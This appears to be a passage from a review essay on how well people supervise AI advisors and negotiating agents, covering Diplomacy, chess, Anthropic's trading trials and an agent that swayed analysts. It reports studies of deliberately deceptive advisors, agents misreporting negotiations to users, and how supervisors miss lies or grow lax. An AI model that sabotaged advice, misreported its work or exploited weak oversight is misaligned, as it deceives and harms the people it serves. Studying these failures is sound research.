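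Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and point to the many who rely on software to choose their routes, films and dates. The two findings can both hold if people trust an algorithm until they see it fail.

Horowitz and Kahn looked for both errors among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most.

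The researchers interpret this curve as a move from aversion to overconfidence and then to a more balanced view. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the new answer is wrong, and the curve combines right and wrong advice. The participants were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice rounds without a time limit, hardly more than they would have got by guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to follow an algorithm, particularly one they believe has been tested extensively.

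Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. For easier rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong, the researchers estimated a modelled 18.2% chance that the public would switch to its answer, compared with 8.3% for the cadets. They suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the public. The model adjusts for this, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and the two surveys were three years apart.

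Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. In the public sample, people rejected correct advice in 45.1% of the trials the researchers counted and followed wrong advice in 9.0%. For cadets, the figures were 44.4% and 3.9%.

The 45.1% figure is probably far too high. The researchers write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals of 1,592 and 516 trials are about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. Only half of those rounds should have involved a contradiction, because the advice was right or wrong at random. If the totals also include the other half, a participant whose first answer was right and who kept it when the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training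 relates to automation bias than about which error is more common.

### Permission to adjust

One remedy for algorithm aversion is to let people change the algorithm's answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own forecasts or those of an algorithm that experts had built. Considerably more people chose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they did better as a result. The preference held even when the researchers allowed only very small changes.

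This may be why so many chip traders preferred the advisor to the delegate. It also suggests a compromise in which the system could let the director change the rent in a draft by up to £500 but require her to start a new message for a larger change. She would have some control, and her edits could do only limited damage to a good offer.

The idea may work less well in bargaining than in forecasting. A small error in a forecast reduces the payoff slightly, but a small change to an offer can lead the other side to reject it. In the chip-trading example, if Ana had asked Ben for nine green chips instead of eight, he would have gained nothing and had no reason to accept.

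### What changes when a landlord answers

Experiments on tasks with a right answer usually count all mistakes equally, whereas in a negotiation some cost far more than others. Suppose the system drafts 40 messages to the landlord and 36 of them are good. The director replaces one of the four bad drafts with a good message, but she also replaces four good drafts with bad ones of her own. Only 33 messages are now good, so she has lowered accuracy. But if the bad draft would have cost the practice £5,000 and each of her bad replacements costs £500, she has saved £3,000. A supervisor can be worth having even if she lowers the average quality of the messages, as long as she catches the expensive mistakes. The experiments on time pressure don't show whether people are better at catching expensive mistakes than other ones.

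The director will also have trouble learning when to trust the system. Participants in the forecasting studies could see how accurate the algorithm had been, but she never finds out what the landlord would have said to a different offer. His refusals may also mislead her. In the chip game, the programs that Qian and colleagues wrote earned more than people did, even though other players often refused their offers. A supervisor who treats each refusal as an error could lose trust in a very good system.

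The largest difference between these experiments and a real negotiation is that the landlord can choose when to put the director under pressure. Swaroop and colleagues scattered poor advice at random, so it was no more likely to arrive when people were tired or distracted. A landlord who has noticed that the practice approves everything quickly on Friday afternoons can hold back his worst clause until then and ask for an answer by five. An advisor that wanted to deceive the director could time its requests in the same way. The experiments may therefore understate how often people would follow poor advice when negotiating with a clever opponent.

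The director, however, knows things that the participants in these experiments didn't. She is better than the system at judging what the practice needs, though worse at comparing packages. The meta-analysis suggests that she should check the part she is good at, so it would be better for the system to ask whether a break clause is still worth £9,000 to her than to ask her to approve a complete offer. There is little direct evidence for dividing the work this way. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, these pairs outperformed the better partner working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

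## Experiments with advisors in Diplomacy and chess

Unlike the tasks with right answers, Diplomacy and chess have opponents who try to make the person fail and who respond to every move. In some experiments, the advisors lied as well. Researchers can check the advice afterwards because strong programs can estimate how good each move was.

### Seven players and no binding promises

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres, which serve as points. Each turn, the players exchange private messages, write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, and reveal them all at once. The powers start roughly equal, so players need allies to get ahead. But only one player can win outright, and nobody can enforce a promise. France may agree to support a German attack and then march into Germany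 instead.

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the full game of Diplomacy. One part chooses moves, and a language model writes messages to fit them. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

Wins alone don't show whether Cicero negotiates well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero took the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled.

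To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned orders before any messages went out. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient followed it and hadn't already planned to. By this measure, 21.1% of people's suggestions to other people were persuasive, compared with 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions to people. In 180 further games, copies of Cicero played one another with different kinds of messages. Even with the most useful kind, Cicero gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than with random messages, whereas it gained 2.8 more by playing France instead of Russia. Cicero apparently wins through its moves, and its messages add little.

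The persuasion figures may slightly understate Cicero's persuasiveness. Players knew that a program was taking part and became good at recognising it, so some may have ignored a sensible suggestion because it came from a program. People in the points-splitting experiment likewise offered worse terms to opponents labelled AI.

### Advice on moves and messages

A program that chooses moves better than people but is less persuasive looks like a good partner for them. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an advisor called Pholus, which shows a player what Cicero would do in her position and updates its advice whenever she sends a message. In 12 games with 41 human players, the researchers randomly assigned each player to one of four conditions every turn: no advice, suggested messages, suggested moves, or both.

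Some of the players were veterans from online Diplomacy communities and tournaments. The novices came from university board game clubs and had never played.

| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These rates probably understate the influence of the advice, since an advisor can be useful even when the person accepts none of its proposals. Many players reworded a suggested message instead of accepting it. In one of the paper's examples, the person playing Austria planned an aggressive opening that relied on help from Italy and Russia. Pholus suggested a defensive one, and the player combined the two, allying with Italy against Turkey but keeping a unit back in case Russia attacked.

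Gu and colleagues then estimated how each kind of advice related to the supply centres a player gained or lost in a turn. Players did best with both kinds and slightly better than average with suggested moves alone. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 supply centres per turn, or 0.7 over 14 turns. Suggested messages alone were also associated with worse results. This fits Cicero's record of strong tactics and weak negotiation, but effects this small could easily be due to chance, since the study covered only 12 games.

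The paper makes the stronger claim that advice let novices compete with veterans and sometimes beat them. In five games where a novice received both kinds of advice, the novice was eliminated once and finished the other four with more supply centres than at the start. Three or four of the seven players are usually eliminated, so a player of average skill would have about a 20% chance of being eliminated at most once in five games. Beginners usually do worse than average, which makes the result somewhat more impressive, but five games is a small sample.

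Players could also give Pholus only limited feedback. They couldn't tell it what they were trying to do, so it had to infer this from the messages they sent and the moves they entered. It sometimes recommended attacking a power that the player wanted as an ally. Gu and colleagues suggest that future versions should take account of broad aims, such as "ally with Germany and prioritize defeating Austria", which would be the equivalent of a mandate.

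One player did well to ignore advice from Pholus. Playing as Italy, they had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested a reply that would have shifted the blame. The player instead asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, to help hold the city. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept Warsaw.

Veterans may also have rejected good advice because it went against their habits. Diplodocus, another Meta program, plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the program often abandoned areas that people would consider vital to defend, so that it could push into others. One experienced player suspected that people could improve their average results by copying one of its strategies, but hated the idea of throwing away a promising game to do so.

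That reluctance is easier to defend in a negotiation that happens only once. The director may sensibly turn down a tactic that usually saves £3,000 but sometimes loses her the building.

### Teams of people and chess engines

Chess has a much longer record of people working with machines that play better than they do. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults an engine during the game. Eight "freestyle" tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008, open to people, programs and "centaurs", which combine the two and give the person the final say. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024), a centaur consistently finished first, although the programs were already stronger than any human player.

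Engines have become much stronger since then. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, summarises a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues that compared conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. Once strong enough engines were involved, a person's own chess ability predicted results less well, and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the engines began to matter, so people contributed mostly before the game.

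The survey calls human intervention in individual moves an "asymmetric error channel" when the machine is much stronger than the human, because the machine makes few mistakes that the human could correct and many good moves that the human could spoil.

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested the limits of this using programs for both partners. Maia, which learned only from human games, stood in for a strong amateur with a rating of 1900. Its partner was Leela, an engine trained only by playing against itself. The team played any move they agreed on, and when they disagreed, a third program, the manager, picked one of their two moves. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. In the first experiment, the partners were about equally strong.

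| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team, with a strong chess engine as manager | 0.478 to 0.501 |
| Team, with a manager trained to pick the right partner | 0.544 |
| Team, with a manager that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.799 |

The strong engine was a surprisingly poor manager. At its highest setting, it would have scored 0.942 by playing the games itself, but the team scored only about 0.5 when the engine chose between its partners' moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, even though two weaker players had to continue from there. The trained manager didn't see the proposed moves. It had learned from the results of earlier games which partner to trust in each kind of position.

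A supervisor can make the same mistake as the strong engine. A skilled negotiator might approve a tough opening offer because she knows how she would handle the landlord's angry reply, even though the AI system will have to answer it.

The researchers then paired Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela, and made the opponent stronger to match. Both managers still did better than Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the two strongest. The manager that could simulate the opponent still did considerably better, and it used Maia sparingly. So a few of Maia's human-like moves were still valuable, but neither realistic manager could identify them.

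Leela also played without looking ahead, which makes it much weaker than a modern tournament engine. The gap between a person and the best engines is therefore wider than the simulation covered. On this evidence, a person who overrules one of the best engines move by move will probably make its play worse.

The conclusion doesn't apply to everything a negotiator does, because both partners in a chess team want the same thing and see the same board. The human partner had no private information for Leela to ask about, such as the director's knowledge of the shaky client. Chess can indicate how well a supervisor would choose between two offers once the system knows what she wants. People in the chip-trading game also added little to that kind of choice.

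### Catching another player's lies

A person might still be useful if she could spot a dishonest counterpart. In the 24 games with Cicero, players marked each message they sent as true or false and each message they received as honest or not. People sent one another 45 deliberate lies among about 2,276 messages. The recipients flagged 162 messages as lies, but only five of those were. A random selection of 162 messages would have included about three lies.

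Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people flagged 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Yet by a program's count, Cicero broke a specific commitment to a human player in only 0.76% of its messages, compared with 1.5% for messages between people. The count is rough, since only about half of the broken commitments the program identified were real. Players may have mistaken clumsy replies for evasive ones.

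Many of the same researchers then built a program to warn players about deceptive proposals. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that such proposals tend to look too good to be true. Their program extracts the moves that a message proposes, then runs a counterfactual test, using Cicero's estimates of each player's prospects to compare what would happen if one side or the other acted differently.

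Suppose Italy asks France to send the army that guards Marseilles against Germany, and promises to attack Germany too. The program calculates three quantities:

- **Bait:** how much better off France would be if it joined in than if it kept to its own plan, assuming that Italy keeps its promise.
- **Switch:** how much France would lose, having joined in, if Italy betrayed it.
- **Edge:** how much more Italy would gain by betraying a France that had joined in than one that had kept to its own plan.

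Suppose France's prospects are worth 30 if both France and Italy attack Germany, 22 if only Italy does, and 12 if France attacks while Italy takes Marseilles. The bait is 8 (30 − 22) and the switch is 18 (30 − 12). If Italy's betrayal is worth 28 when France has left Marseilles and 20 when it hasn't, the edge is also 8 (28 − 20). An offer with a large bait, switch and edge deserves scrutiny. But honest alliances can have the same features, because any ally who relies on another can be hurt by betrayal. The program therefore passes the three numbers and the wording of the message to a neural network trained on messages that their senders had marked as true or false.

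The researchers tested the program on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which were lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the program flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test plus wording | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Same, after people corrected the extracted moves | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Language model judges each message | 0.095 | 0.551 |
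| Language model compares promises with predicted moves | 0.147 | 0.065 |

The counterfactual program flagged 20 messages as lies and was wrong about one, but it missed 61 of the 80 lies. The language model caught more than half of the lies by flagging 45.5% of all messages, which would make its warnings useless. It was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then, so the comparison is weak evidence about what current models could do.

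The 95% precision could partly be luck, because there were so few warnings. In a much larger set of games between people and Cicero, 72.7% of the program's warnings were correct. The people who checked the warnings saw only the messages and final orders, so they could confirm a broken promise about a move but not a lie about anything else.

Of the 61 lies that the program missed, 41 contained no specific proposal to analyse. For example, a player might falsely claim to be loyal or invent an excuse for yesterday's attack. In the lease negotiation, the test could examine "sign today and I'll add the break clause next month" but not "another applicant is coming on Friday".

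The director could test the first of those by hand. At £95,000 for seven years, if the landlord never added the clause, he would be £3,000 a year better off and she would have a lease she would otherwise have refused. She can see that the clause should be in the contract before she signs without deciding whether he is honest.

Wongkamjan and colleagues hope that warnings will make players stop and question an offer, but they have not tested the warnings in a live game. A system that catches one lie in four might do harm if players come to trust every message it doesn't flag.

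### Advisors who lie

A dishonest advisor is harder to deal with than a dishonest counterpart, because the person has asked for its help. In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) set up a game to test whether a weak player can benefit from advice when most of his advisors want him to lose. The player had three considerably stronger advisors and knew that two of them were working against him, but not which two. The advisors were people standing in for AI systems, and the opponent was a chess program.

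In the first game, the player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and his advisors about 1500 to 1600. They talked in an online chat for two and a half hours, and Alex won. Afterwards he put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest advisor.

*Deception Chess* includes comments from the participants that explain how Alex could win while trusting the wrong person. He had concentrated on judging the moves instead of testing the advisors. He took agreement among all three advisors as a strong sign that a move was good, and he avoided risky positions even when advisors urged him into them. He found it much easier to pick the best of several moves than to think of a good one himself.

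The dishonest advisor Alex trusted gave almost entirely good advice because he planned to betray Alex later, but the opponent's position collapsed before he had the chance. At one point this advisor warned that a strong-looking queen move would get the queen trapped, a danger he thought he had made up. Alex believed him and chose another move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake that his honest advisor had supported.

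Late in the game, the honest advisor recommended a sacrifice that led to a simple win, but everyone was wary of it and Alex played something else. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest advisor should avoid recommending moves that look suspicious, even when they are right. A truthful AI system would face the same choice if it rated the seven-year lease best but predicted that the director would distrust the idea.

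The second game, by contrast, ended in a loss. Max, who was new to chess, had three advisors rated around 1900, and some of the early confusion was over how to write down moves. With time running out, one of the liars urged him to take a rook, which the honest advisor called a horrible blunder. Max took it, lost his queen and soon lost the game. Afterwards, he was sure that the advisor who had suggested the capture had been lying. Once he learned that there was a second liar, he identified him too, with 90% confidence.

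The player who misjudged his advisors won, while the one who judged them correctly lost. Zane later wrote that he organised only two games, which is too few to establish a pattern. The games also differed in the player's skill, the advisors' skill and the opponent, and neither opponent was likely to have set clever traps. But they illustrate that knowing who is lying doesn't help someone who has no time to work out what is wrong with the advice.

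Alex and Max knew that they had dishonest advisors, but Voo's master's thesis, *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations* (2025), tested people who did not know. Pairs of participants acted out a corporate negotiation, each with an assistant based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each pair, one participant's assistant gave genuine help, while the other's pretended to help but gave harmful advice. Participants with the harmful assistant did significantly worse, and Voo reports that they consistently failed to detect the deception.

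This is weak evidence. The thesis had 43 participants, some of whom negotiated directly against the AI system instead of in pairs. That group's agreement rate, 95.7%, would fit 22 deals out of 23, which would leave only ten pairs, and so ten people with a harmful assistant. Their opponents had helpful assistants, so the design can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the advantage the opponents gained from good advice. People who don't expect sabotage may also attribute bad advice to incompetence.

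Newer models have appeared in these games mainly as players. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game on its own behalf. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* describes an informal test in which 605 people played against AI models at a game that rewards betrayal and won 88.4% of the time. The models may have lost because they played badly, rather than because people saw through their lies. No published experiment seems to have given people a current model as a live advisor in Diplomacy or chess, let alone one that might be working against them.

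### Which errors people caught

People were best at catching advice that conflicted with something they already knew. The player who held Warsaw knew that Turkey had a unit next door and could be asked for help. Alex could compare rival moves on the board, and his advisors disagreed, so somebody usually pointed out what was wrong with a bad suggestion. A supervisor with a single advisor doesn't hear this kind of disagreement unless she asks for a second proposal or writes her own.

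The people in these experiments were poor at judging whether someone meant what they said. Diplomacy players did little better than chance at spotting lies, Alex trusted the wrong advisor, and Voo's participants suspected nothing. Max did identify the liars, but he could use that knowledge only after the game.

Both Alex and the Diplomacy expert were also wary of good moves that looked reckless.

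## Agents that negotiate real goods and contracts

The players in the Diplomacy and chess experiments saw each piece of advice before they acted on it, but a person who sends an agent to bargain may see only the result. Anthropic has run two trials of this kind with its employees' own belongings. Each employee talked to an AI system for a few minutes, the agents traded among themselves, and the employees found out afterwards what they had bought or given away.

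### A week of trading without check-ins

Anthropic ran Project Deal for a week in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. The 69 participants worked in its San Francisco office, and each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. The answers went into each agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system, and they never went back to their users, even to confirm a sale. (Anthropic adds that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way.)

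Four markets ran at once with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants learned which one only after completing a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and people then met to exchange the goods.

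| Measure | Difference with the stronger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Sale price of 44 items that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Sale price, adjusted for the item and the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Purchase price, adjusted for the item and the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
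| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so sellers with the weaker model lost about 13% of the price. Some gaps were much larger. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Those averages cover different goods, though, and the adjusted estimate of the effect of the buyer's model is only $2.45, less than half of the $5.55 gap. Anthropic warns that even the adjusted figures may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

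### What a price tells the person who gets it

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage.

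The rankings are weak evidence for this. If 61% of people in general would prefer the Opus results, as 17 of these 28 did, a test with 28 people would detect the preference only about one time in six. People also ranked each market by everything they had bought and sold in it, so someone might sensibly prefer a market where she overpaid for a bicycle to one where she didn't get one.

A better explanation of why the disadvantage is hard to see is that the price gap varied widely between items. Across the 44 matched items, the gap between an item's two prices averaged $3.64, and the p-value implies a standard deviation of about $9. If the gaps followed a bell curve, Haiku would have got the better price for about one item in three. A seller would need to sell roughly 25 items through both models to be reasonably sure which was better. The average participant in the real market took part in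 between five and six deals, counting both purchases and sales.

Participants had more information than most supervisors would, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets before they answered the survey. An ordinary owner of a broken bicycle would see a single sale at $38 and have no obvious reason to complain. Almost half of the participants (46%) said they would pay for such a service. They may well have been right to, but their satisfaction is poor evidence that they got good prices.

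This is a problem for any method that uses a supervisor's ratings of results to train or choose a delegate. Training on her approval of the $38 sale would lead the agent to repeat it. She could judge the price better if she could compare it with, for example, recent sales of similar bicycles.

An owner might also do better to look earlier. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. The Opus agent asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid it up, whereas the Haiku agent asked for $40 and then lowered its price. An owner who saw the $40 listing could have looked up what such stones cost and raised the price before anyone replied, but by the time she saw the $35 sale, it was too late to change the price.

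### Tone, prices and facts about the user

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, including one who wanted colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Others asked for hard bargaining. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had given aggressive instructions. These participants' goods sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the difference. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay significantly less.

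These estimates don't rule out quite large effects. Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item (p = 0.43), but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −8 to +18 points. Participants also chose their own style, and those who wanted hard bargaining may have differed in other ways.

Naming a figure in the interview apparently had more effect than making a request about tone. But people ask higher prices for better goods, so the director in the lease example can't conclude that a bolder figure in her mandate would get her a better rent.

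Some odd results were unrelated to bargaining skill. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, said it had been slow to reply because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks the model was playing the part of a person chatting online.

The agent could have prevented the first mistake by asking the user one question, and the user would probably have caught the second by glancing at the draft. Both concern the user's own life, which she knows better than any model does. Agents in Project Deal couldn't consult their users, so the trial can't show how many such mistakes people would have caught, or how many good deals they would have delayed or spoiled by intervening.

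### Five minutes of conversation about books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. They spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, then sent an agent to trade with other people's agents. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business news site Realtid, reports 201 participants.

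Each participant also ranked ten books. The agent's own ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs. (NDTV Profit reports that the agents received these ranked lists, but in Anthropic's account the researchers used them to score how well the agents represented people.)

Ten books make 45 pairs. An agent that ranked the books at random would agree with its user on about half the pairs, or 22 to 23, while 61% is about 27. One in five random rankings would do at least that well, so a score of 61% is weak evidence about any single agent. But an average of 61% over some 200 people is far too high to be luck.

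The choices an agent can make with such a ranking are less impressive. If both sets of preferences follow a bell curve, the book an agent ranks first would on average be about its user's fourth favourite of the ten, while a random pick would fall between fifth and sixth. Random ranking is also easy to beat, because some books appeal to most people. An agent that had never spoken to its user could probably agree with her on more than half of the pairs, so the five-minute chat may add less than 11 percentage points.

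Anthropic reports that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users. The two losses can be measured separately because users' own rankings can be compared with the agents' versions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best possible distribution of the books would score 0.90 by the users' rankings. The distribution that looks best by the agents' inaccurate rankings scores 0.72 on the same measure, and the agents reach 0.68. Missing information then accounts for 0.18 of the shortfall and poor trading for 0.04, which is the most that better tactics could recover.

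*3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, in Search Engine Journal, tested how shopping agents choose when they don't know what the user wants. Three Claude models received the same 20 products and no information about the shopper except the search words, and each request was repeated 50 times. Asked for coffee beans, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50 because it considered that the safest choice. The agents weren't haggling, but their defaults were consistent, so a shopper who dislikes medium roast would get the wrong coffee nearly every time from Opus 5, the most powerful of the three.

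### Ruthless agents and stronger models

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Each rerun starts with the same people and books, so comparing the reruns can show how much the model or the instructions change the result.

In the live trial, according to Realtid, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half had instructions to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus raised the score by about 0.12, six times as much. A stronger model may also infer more from the same conversation, so its advantage may not come entirely from better bargaining.

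This is better evidence about tone than Project Deal's, because Anthropic decided which agents would be ruthless. The ruthless agents may have done better partly because the other agents were generous. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, says that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their users' lists so that everyone could take one home. Many employees would presumably have made the same choice among colleagues, and if so, the score counts an outcome they wanted as a loss.

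Instructions mattered much more in the MIT competition and in the experimental market that Imas, Lee and Misra set up. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings in Project Deal are somewhat in tension with theirs. Differences in how widely the instructions varied may explain much of this. Entrants in the competition spent days writing complete strategies, whereas Project Swap compared two attitudes. The step from Haiku to Opus, however, spans most of Anthropic's model range. With two similar models and two very different prompts, the instructions could easily matter more than the model.

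Neither trial measured the value of letting agents ask people questions during trading. In Project Deal, the agents couldn't do so. In Project Swap, people had their conversation before trading began, and consulting 201 employees again for each of dozens of reruns would have been impractical for Anthropic.

Its results suggest that a question would help when an agent is considering swapping one book for another. If the agent judges that pair as well as it judges pairs on average, it will pick the book its user prefers 61% of the time, whereas the user could answer almost perfectly in a few seconds. By the value-of-information rule, the agent should ask her only about books that someone is offering. A third trial could let a random half of the agents send their users one such question, and compare the books that each half ended up with.

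People could also correct an agent before it starts negotiating. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. The ranking exercise could serve as that test. The lease system might rank ten sample packages for the director, who would quickly notice if it had placed a plain five-year lease above one with a break clause.

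### Contracts with suppliers

AI agents negotiate binding supplier contracts for Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that no human team could handle so many, and that the rules for governing such agents are still catching up with their use.

There seems to be little independent evidence about who sets the agents' limits at these three companies, which deals a manager has to approve, or whether the terms are better than a human buyer would get. Firms that sell negotiating software publish savings, but these depend on the price used for comparison. Suppose a supplier charged £100,000 last year, asks for £110,000 this year and settles for £102,000. The customer saves about 7% compared with the asking price but pays 2% more than last year. A convincing test would randomly assign similar suppliers to an agent or a human buyer,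 and follow the contracts long enough to see whether suppliers who lowered their prices then delivered late.

The volume of contracts also limits what a supervisor can do. If a company makes 2,000 small deals a year and a manager spends 15 minutes on each, approving them takes her 500 hours, more than a quarter of a working year. She will probably set limits in advance and review only exceptions, such as a price well above last year's. Most of her feedback then changes the rules for future deals.

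Unlike the owner of the bicycle, a company makes enough deals to learn from prices, even when each price is a poor guide by itself. It could give half of its agents one set of instructions and half another, and see within months which half paid less. This feedback comes after the talks and doesn't require anyone to judge an individual offer. But it covers only what the company records, so the company would probably notice a lower price long before it noticed a resentful supplier.

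### How much of the agents' work people read

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. To follow all of it, an employee would have to check an hour of agent work every ten minutes. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

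Most of this work was not negotiation, although the company also processed more contracts as agents spread. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the research, notes that the agents' hours measure computing and tool use, not useful results. It adds that the study can't isolate the effect of AI because Anthropic was growing fast and reorganising at the same time. The researchers combined usage data, calendars, surveys and internal messages with 17 interviews.

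Inc. Russia reports that agents in Claude sessions spend 80% of their time waiting for a person to answer. At that rate, a task that needs one hour of the agent's work takes five. Some of the waiting may come from sessions that people left open overnight. That would do no harm in office work, but a landlord with another applicant may not wait.

Employees have responded by managing their agents instead of reading everything. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work" and describe employees building tools to monitor their agents. According to Inc. Russia, meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%. One employee compared the job to commanding an army of Claudes that all want attention. A similar tool for negotiations could pick out the few messages in which something changed. But the supervisor would then depend on the tool's summary, and Pan and colleagues found that negotiating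 agents sometimes misreport the talks to their own users.

These figures measure how much time people have for checking, not how carefully they check. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia expects supervisors to become less careful over time. He argues that after a system has worked well for months, its supervisor has learned that checking rarely changes anything, but is still responsible when it fails. He bases this on earlier research into automation bias.

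### Experts who adopt an agent's preference

An Anthropic experiment, published on 27 October 2026, shows that close involvement doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked 50 experienced data analysts to use Claude Code, a programming agent, to assess an advice scheme for farms. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the design. Each analyst had to make four choices between two reasonable methods, for instance how to measure productivity. The researchers secretly picked one method at random, and the agent had to argue for it without distorting the data and give way if the evidence went against it.

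The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

Those two figures also give a rough estimate of how much it helps to form an opinion first. The agent's preferences were random, so they should have matched about half of the analysts' stated ones. Analysts who had stated a preference would then have ended up with the agent's method about 77% of the time. For the overall figure to reach 86%, analysts who had not stated one must have done so even more often. This fits Swaroop and colleagues' finding that people follow poor advice less often if they give their own answer first. But the analysts who stated a preference early may have had firmer views to begin with.

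Most analysts seem not to have known how much the agent had influenced them. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from. Just over half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

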